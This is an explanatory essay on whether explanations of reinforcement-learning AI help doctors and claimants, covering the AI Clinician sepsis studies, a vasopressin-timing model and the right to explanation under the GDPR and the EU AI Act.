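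A single disagreement between doctor and policy greatly reduces a patient's weight in the estimate. If all 24 other actions are equally likely under the policy, each has a probability of about 0.0004. A patient whose doctor departed from the policy once then gets 1/2,376 of the weight of an otherwise identical patient whose doctor never did. A record can contain 18 periods, so the estimate depends mainly on the few patients whose doctors agreed with the policy in almost every period.

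On 79,073 admissions to other American intensive-care units, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale from −100 to 100. The news article *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* reports that the system's decision was as good as or better than the doctors' 98 per cent of the time. This figure came from past records, although a hospital manager could easily take it for a result from treating patients.

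Death rates were also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This could be because the recommendations were good or because these patients were less ill. The doses easily match when a patient needs no vasopressor and the system recommends none, and such a patient is probably less ill. Very large gaps can arise only when the actual or the recommended dose is high, which is more common in severe illness. The records also leave out things that doctors see at the bedside and act on.

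Jeter (2019) questioned the result in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* and complained that such research receives relatively little oversight. The system's makers responded to outside reviews by publishing further details in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

### What 86 doctors prescribed

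Several of the AI Clinician's makers also tested how doctors respond to it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients shown on a computer. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients, with one of four displays for each:

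- the patient's data alone;
- the data and a chart of the doses other doctors had given to patients in the same state;
- the data and the AI Clinician's recommended doses;
- the data, the recommended doses and an explanation.

Different doctors saw the same patient with different displays, so the researchers could measure how far each display shifted the doses from those chosen with the data alone.

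| Added to the patient's data | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient with every display, so they don't seem to have spent extra time studying the explanation. The figures count shifts in either direction, and there was no correct dose to compare the prescriptions with, so the figures cannot show whether prescribing improved.

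The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for their state. A doctor can see from this list why the system grouped the patient with certain others, but not why that group should receive a particular dose. Some doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. The result is good evidence against this kind of explanation, which is common in medical research, but weak evidence about explanations that compare the expected effects of different doses.

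Doctors rated the explanations poorly, with trainees giving them 2.22 out of 5 and senior doctors 1.97. Their ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained recommendations. A hospital that surveyed its doctors about an explanation would therefore learn little about how the explanation affects what they prescribe.

### Clinicians who accepted part of the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues watched clinicians reach their decisions. They rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients. They deliberately picked moments when the system's recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done. Each participant saw four displays, always in this order:

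- no recommendation;
- a recommendation in words;
- the recommendation with a chart of the five measurements that contributed most to the patient's state;
- the recommendation with a chart of five possible treatments, ranked by the system's estimates and coloured by how often past clinicians had chosen them.

Participants rated the system 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the chart of measurements than when they saw words alone. They also rated how much the system had increased their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the system's treatment about 42 per cent of the time with every version of the advice, compared with 33 per cent with no advice. They made only 24 decisions with each display, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Because the displays appeared in a fixed order, some of the rise in ratings may also have come from growing familiarity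 with the system.

One clinician rejected a recommendation because they could not see why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a substance measured to check the kidneys, "would lead to starting fluids and not vasopressors". The chart did not answer this because Sivaraman and colleagues had made it by training separate models to predict which state a patient belonged to, then calculating Shapley values for those models. Like the list in the 86-doctor experiment, the chart explained why the patient was placed in a particular group, not why the system recommended a particular dose.

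The researchers sorted the participants into four groups by how they used the advice.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions the advice did not influence | Decisions that followed it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 of 21 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 18 of 36 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 6 of 9 | 3 |
| Trust | 2 | 0 of 6 | 3 |

Half of the participants negotiated. They might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or give one treatment first and wait. One planned to start with fluids and add the vasopressor if the patient hadn't responded within a couple of hours. Counting only accepted and rejected recommendations would miss such decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation closest to an appropriate use of the system, because these clinicians saw several reasonable treatments and overrode the advice for specific reasons. This judgement is about how the clinicians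 decided, since nobody knows which treatments would have worked best.

Many objections concerned the system's data or its doses rather than a lack of explanations. Eleven participants wanted to examine the patient, for instance by raising the legs to see how the circulation responded, but the system had no such information. Others thought its fluid doses absurdly small, and one compared 75 ml over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". The doses were small because the developers had set the dose levels so that each covered a similar number of past treatments, and most four-hour periods had involved little fluid. The doctors found this weakness by comparing the recommendations with their own practice.

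Participants also rated cases 1.08 points harder with the charts of ranked treatments than with no advice. They may have been considering options they would otherwise have overlooked, but some clinicians spent time on a chart and then did what they had already planned.

### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

None of these experiments included clearly dangerous advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested such advice with 38 doctors in a mock ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw six patients. The advice was safe for four of them and recommended an extreme overdose or underdose for the other two.

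The doctors examined each patient and chose doses, then saw the advice and chose again. The screen also showed four explanations at once:

- a description of how much better the system rated its recommendation than the alternatives;
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death;
- the five most important measurements;
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system's training.

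The doctors said they would stop the system from giving the doses automatically for 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92 per cent for the unsafe ones because it also counts cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion. In the remaining cases, about six of 76, the doctor did neither.

The researchers also measured how far the advice moved each doctor:

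influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who first chose 100 ml an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150 would score 0.25. Whether the advice was safe had no significant effect on this score. A doctor can therefore refuse an extreme dose and still move towards it, and the yes-or-no question would not reveal this.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of these doctors looked. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. The doctors looked at each explanation 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group. According to Festor and colleagues,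 the doctors also did not return to the monitor or the patient's chart more often after unsafe advice. They probably recognised the extreme doses from experience.

The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, much higher than in the 86-doctor experiment. But their ratings of each type of explanation did not correlate with how often they looked at it.

These results do not show that explanations are useless against unsafe advice. For each patient, the researchers used the same explanations with the safe and the unsafe recommendation, so doctors could not use them to tell the two apart. Every doctor also saw explanations, so there was no group without explanations for comparison. The experiment shows that doctors catch most gross errors. Subtler errors, such as a dose a third too high, would be harder to notice.

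### An explanation that revealed the error

In another experiment, the explanations did point to the problem. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read descriptions and viewed chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a deliberately biased model. Half of the participants also saw the explanations, which were heat maps of the X-rays.

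Without AI, the participants were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

| AI predictions | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model, though the data are compatible with anything from a benefit of 7.2 points to a further loss of 2.7. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps clearly marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Unlike the planted hints in Breakout, a bright patch over bone on an X-ray lies close to the organs that matter, so a clinician may assume that the model has detected something there.

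Jabbour and colleagues studied a diagnostic classifier, so their figures do not predict how often doctors would follow bad advice on treating sepsis. A diagnosis has an accepted answer, whereas a doctor treating sepsis can give part of a dose, watch the patient and adjust. But the experiment does show that trained clinicians can see evidence of a fault and still follow the faulty advice, and this problem is not specific to classifiers.

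Other medical studies have had similar results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners, only 10 per cent of whom disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

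### Designs that make doctors check

Cognitive forcing designs try to reduce over-reliance by making people think about a case before they can accept a recommendation, for example by asking for their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such designs can work. In the mock ward, all the doctors chose their own doses before they saw the advice. This may have helped them refuse the unsafe recommendations, but we can't tell without a comparison group that saw the advice immediately.

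An explanation can also lead people to look back at the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports this effect for explanations that readers of chest X-rays could verify against the image. This is encouraging, but a hospital would also want to know whether the extra checking led to fewer wrong decisions.

Researchers can test whether doctors use an explanation's content by giving them a false explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, in which researchers shuffled the measurements and their supposed contributions to an insulin dose without telling the doctors. If doctors are as confident with the shuffled explanation as with the real one, the mere presence of an explanation is reassuring them.

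Sivaraman and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, changes to the recommendation itself. A system could, for instance, recommend fluids without vasopressors, and give an exact dose only where the dose is known to affect survival. It could also compare giving two treatments together with giving one after the other, the choice many negotiating clinicians were trying to make.

### When to start vasopressin

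More recent work on sepsis has addressed a simpler decision. Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second one, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to train a model to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The model's reward combined survival with short-term signs of improvement, such as better blood pressure and a lower norepinephrine dose.

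The researchers then compared its recommendations with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The model would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31 per cent. It would also have started the drug earlier, at a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock instead of 5, and at a lower median dose of norepinephrine, 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment matched the recommendations had 19 per cent lower odds of dying in hospital.

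To explain the model, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated SHAP values for the measurements at the moments when it recommended starting vasopressin. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such scores are not guaranteed to show what the model would recommend if a measurement were higher.

Many doctors will encounter the policy as a few averages. A clinical review, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, presents it through the two median doses, 0.20 and 0.37. In the middle half of the patients for whom the model recommended vasopressin, the norepinephrine dose at that moment ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, so 0.20 was not a threshold that the model applied. A doctor who started vasopressin at 0.20 in every patient would be following a different policy, which the study did not evaluate.

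Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use the study to teach clinicians how to assess such research. Their criticisms concern matters that an explanation of the finished model would not reveal:

- The model received −20 for a death and +1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. Small rewards can accumulate hour after hour, and 21 of them would outweigh a death if one ignores the discount on later rewards.
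- The records lacked important information, such as whether the patient had received the right antibiotics. An unrecorded factor associated with both vasopressin and survival could explain the whole result if each association were about 46 per cent.
- The researchers compared the model with simple rules that start vasopressin later than current guidelines suggest. One rule waited for a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, although many doctors start at 0.25 to 0.5.

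The last criticism matters because doctors wouldn't need the model if starting at 0.25 worked as well. They could instead use a rule that they can read and remember. Murray and colleagues also praise the study for using several independent datasets and running many checks on the results.

Doctors who commented on the study were cautious. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Lesnick, summarising it for other doctors, called it "interesting but not practice-changing". The researchers plan to introduce the model in hospitals, according to HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock*.

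### Trials in place of reasons

Several of the clinicians whom Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed said that their trust would depend on evidence published before they used the system. One would have found it useful if a study in a leading medical journal had shown that it improved outcomes. Two suggested a randomised trial. Another wanted the system to match his or her decisions 95 per cent of the time. Such a system would save work but could not improve on that clinician's treatment.

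The 86 doctors in the earlier experiment rated the importance of randomised trials at 3.33 out of 5 and of observational evidence at 3.01. They rated the usefulness of the explanations at only about 2 out of 5. The questions differed, so the ratings are not directly comparable, but they fit what the interviewed clinicians said.

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so the groups should be alike even in ways nobody recorded. It can show that patients do better under a policy even if nobody knows why the policy works. But it measures average benefit, so a doctor still has to decide whether a recommendation suits a particular patient. The interviewed clinicians agreed that good evidence about the system would not replace their judgement in individual cases.

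Such trials are difficult to run because doctors may not follow a system until a trial supports it, and a trial can't measure the system's effect if they don't follow it. Researchers would also have to decide how to count negotiation, such as when a doctor gives half the recommended fluid two hours late.

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and trials have tested a similar idea. A 2026 review, *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, reports that two large randomised trials of starting vasopressors early found no improvement in survival. Observational studies had disagreed, mainly because their patients differed in how ill they were. The trials applied one strategy to everyone, whereas the AI Clinician varies its advice by patient, so they don't refute it. According to the review,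 a benefit for certain patients is also plausible. But the trials are a reason to doubt large gains estimated from records alone.

A randomised trial of when to start vasopressin is also planned or under way. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes hospitals that alternate between starting vasopressin when the total vasopressor dose reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and waiting until it reaches 0.4. Doctors could apply the result without understanding any model. Researchers would then have to compare Kalimouttou and colleagues' model with the better threshold to find out whether its more complicated advice saves additional lives.

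## Governments: briefings on AlphaGo and the explanations that law requires

A clinical trial can show whether a system helps patients, but governments also have to decide what its makers and users must explain, and to whom. In the years after AlphaGo's matches, some influential people outside computer science wrote about this problem.

### What Kissinger learned from a talk on Go

In 2015 Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, almost skipped a conference session on AI but stayed for a talk about a program that would soon challenge the best Go players. Aleteia (2018), an online magazine, identifies the speaker as a member of the DeepMind team. The talk led to Kissinger's 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*, *How the Enlightenment Ends*.

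Kissinger recalls the speaker saying that the computer started from Go's basic rules, played innumerable games against itself and learned from its mistakes. That describes AlphaZero well, but AlphaGo first learned from human games. An official who relied on Kissinger's account might not think to ask what data a system had learned from, which is essential to know if the system was trained on hospital records.

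Kissinger also writes that AI "establishes its own objectives", but AlphaGo's designers chose its objective when they set its reward. His later statement that AI knows only one purpose, to win, is closer to the truth. Who sets the objective matters for policy because a government can require people who choose a reward to disclose and defend it. Kissinger also describes AI systems as constantly changing while they take in new data, but AlphaGo's networks did not learn during a game.

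Kissinger's concern about explanation has held up better. He imagines someone asking a driverless car to justify a decision, and suggests that its truthful answer might be "You would not understand". AlphaGo's makers could offer more than that, because they had the record of its search, but they could not give its reasons in the terms Go players use. Kissinger also asked whether people could learn AlphaGo's new moves, and later studies of professionals suggest they learned at least some.

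He proposed that the US government consider a presidential commission to develop a national vision for AI, but he did not propose a rule about what a system must explain.

### The House of Lords committee

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had proposed such a rule two months earlier in *AI in the UK* (2018). The committee said it was unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. They accepted that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks.

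The committee distinguished technical transparency, which lets experts see how a system works, from explainability, which gives people understandable reasons for its decisions. It expected explainability to be more useful to the public in most cases. Publishing all of AlphaGo's weights would provide technical transparency but not explainability.

The rule is hard to apply. Even the most detailed tracing of a chess network covers only part of the calculation behind a move, so a strict reading of "full" would exclude every deep network. A looser reading would allow explanations that merely satisfy people, which a language model can easily produce. The rule also ignores performance, so it would allow a readable system that gives poor advice and might exclude one that had saved lives in a randomised trial.

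### A refused phone contract

European law gives some people a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under Article 15, that person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU settled much of what this phrase means.

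A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that rates people's creditworthiness. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it had disclosed to her also showed very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

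CK then tried to have the ruling enforced, and a court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert said this included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

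### Why a formula is not enough

The Court ruled that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It reasoned that people cannot contest a decision effectively unless they understand the reasons for it, so the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet that standard. Companies must explain their systems even when those systems are complex.

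The Court suggested that a company could explain a credit score by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. The company can find this out by running its system again with altered data, the kind of direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough for CK.

It is less clear how CK could check that an explanation is true. The Court said that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the score it gave her and the assessment behind the refusal. But if a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Officials or judges with no training in machine learning may then have to check whether the explanation is true, and they would need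 an expert who can test the system.

Lawyers summarise the ruling differently. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, companies must provide detailed information on the data and formulas. This is in tension with the Court's statement that a complex formula alone is insufficient. The two are compatible if a company may have to disclose the formula in addition to a plain explanation, but the Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum.

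The right also depends on whether a computer really made the decision alone. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. The rule may therefore still apply when an employee signs the decision but always accepts the computer's result. How much independent judgement the employee must exercise for the rule not to apply is still open to argument.

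These rules may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the European Commission's proposed GDPR amendment would abandon the principle that automated decisions are forbidden except in limited cases. EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft compromise among member states removed that change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but it is not yet law.

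### Who owes an explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more situations because it also applies when a person makes the final decision. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems. Some of these are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who receives public benefits. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already need an independent safety check, such as many medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

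| Rule | Who owes the explanation | Who receives it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation responsible for an automated decision | Person affected | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, through the system's design | Person overseeing the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected | August 2026, at least formally |

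Under Article 13 of the Act, a deployer must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and limits, and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where applicable, the instructions must also cover its performance for particular groups of people and any features that help explain its output. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the Act's text with the latest changes marked.

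Article 14 requires a design that lets the employee overseeing the system understand its limits, notice when something is going wrong, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The employee must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for the tendency to over-rely on a machine. The provider therefore has to consider how people respond to a display as well as whether it is accurate.

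Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Someone with a full right to an explanation under the GDPR would use that instead.

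### The dates after the 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

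The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that employees understood AI well enough. They now have to help employees develop that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment does not change it. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that duties the amendment does not specifically address still apply from their original dates. On that reading, the Article 86 right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

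The right may have little practical effect before December 2027, however, because it covers only high-risk systems and lawmakers postponed the article that classifies systems as high-risk. The amended Act also generally exempts systems that reach the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Taken literally, this exempts the operators of every system now in use. The amendment does not settle whether the right applies now, and a claimant's lawyer could argue that it does, because Annex III already lists the uses concerned and lawmakers could easily have postponed Article 86 too.

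Deployers will have to tell people when a system in Annex III helped make a decision about them, but Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation, lists this duty among those with new dates. Until December 2027, a person could therefore have a right to an explanation under the Act even though the Act does not yet require anyone to tell them that such a system was used.

### A system that sets a housing supplement

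Suppose a city uses a deep reinforcement learning system to set a monthly housing supplement. The system receives data on each household's income, rent, size and unpaid bills. Its designers set it to gain 100 points if the household still has its home after a year and to lose 1 point for every €200 the city pays. For one claimant, it compares paying €200 a month with paying €100, using the invented estimates below.

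| | €200 a month | €100 a month | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the home | 94 | 90 | −4 |
| Cost to the city | −12 | −6 | +6 |
| Total | 82 | 84 | +2 |

The system cuts her supplement from €200 to €100. If nobody reviews the decision, the Court's ruling on the GDPR applies. The city could rerun the system with altered data and tell her, for example, that it would have set €200 if her rent had been €60 higher. The Court suggested this kind of information, and it comes from the system that made the decision. But it would not reveal that the system accepted a higher risk of her losing her home to save the city €1,200 a year.

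Reward bars would show that trade-off if the developer had trained the system to estimate the two rewards separately. She could then argue that the law entitles her to support according to need, whatever it costs. The trade-off is arguably one of the "principles actually applied", but the Court was considering a credit score and did not discuss systems that choose actions for their future effects. The rerun is also harder to interpret for such systems. If her rent had been higher all year, the system might have paid her more in earlier months, and she might have fewer unpaid bills now. Changing only the rent may therefore produce inputs for a household that could not exist.

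Other explanations would be weaker. A chart of Shapley values could list the rent as important without showing whether a higher rent would raise or lower the payment. A decision tree that imitates the network might give a reason that the network did not use. If the tree replaced the network, as Rudin would prefer, the questions along the claimant's path would be the procedure actually applied, and a short path would probably satisfy the Court. A language model could write the letter in plain words, but the city would have to check the letter's reasons by rerunning the system.

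If a caseworker sees the recommendation and makes the decision, the claimant would probably have to rely on Article 86, unless the caseworker simply accepts whatever the system proposes. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, says that this right covers decisions made with a person involved. Without any method for looking inside the network, the city could explain that the system proposed €100, that the caseworker was free to change the amount, and why the caseworker accepted it.

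Whether that would be enough depends on what "the main elements of the decision" means. If it covers only the caseworker's decision, the city could describe the legal grounds and say little about the network. BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer organisations, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. On that view, the claimant would need to know about the trade-off between her home and the city's costs to object to it. A scholar writing for AlgoSoc, a research programme, expects the right to have limited practical effect, partly because the similar right in the GDPR overshadows it.

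Under Article 13, the city needs other information from the provider, because an explanation of one claimant's payment would hardly help it decide whether to use the system. It would need to know what the reward is, how the system performs for different kinds of household, and what a deliberate search for failures found, like the search that exposed KataGo's weakness. Examples of important decisions, selected as HIGHLIGHTS selects clips, could show officials how the system usually behaves. Lawyers could disagree about whether Article 13 also requires an explanation with every output. The words "where applicable" support a narrower reading, but a deployer could object that it cannot interpret a number without an explanation.

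Article 14 makes it important for the caseworker to know when to reject the system's figure. The reward bars might help, since anyone can see from them that a lower cost outweighed a greater risk, but the experiments with doctors give reason to doubt it. A provider could get better evidence by giving caseworkers some deliberately wrong recommendations and measuring how many they correct.

If the system is on the market before December 2027, these AI Act duties may not apply until its design changes significantly. The provider and the city would still have to comply by 2 August 2030, because a public authority uses the system. It is unclear whether retraining the network on new data would count as a design change, although retraining can greatly change a system's decisions.

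### If the system recommends a treatment

A similar system that recommends drug doses would probably count as a medical device. If it needs an independent safety check, Articles 13 and 14 will apply from August 2028. The Commission can limit these duties where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify how. The hospital would need evidence of the dosing policy's results and limits, and the doctor would need a way to recognise and reject a bad dose. A chart that explains only why the patient resembles certain others would not help either of them much.

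The patient might have no right to an explanation under Article 86, which covers medical devices only if Annex III also lists their use, as it does for sorting emergency patients. The GDPR right would probably not apply either if the doctor used independent judgement, for example by giving half the recommended fluid and waiting. National rules on medical consent may still require the doctor to explain the treatment. But under these two EU laws, a patient could have less right to learn how a system chose a potentially fatal dose than a tenant has to learn why a system cut a payment by €100.
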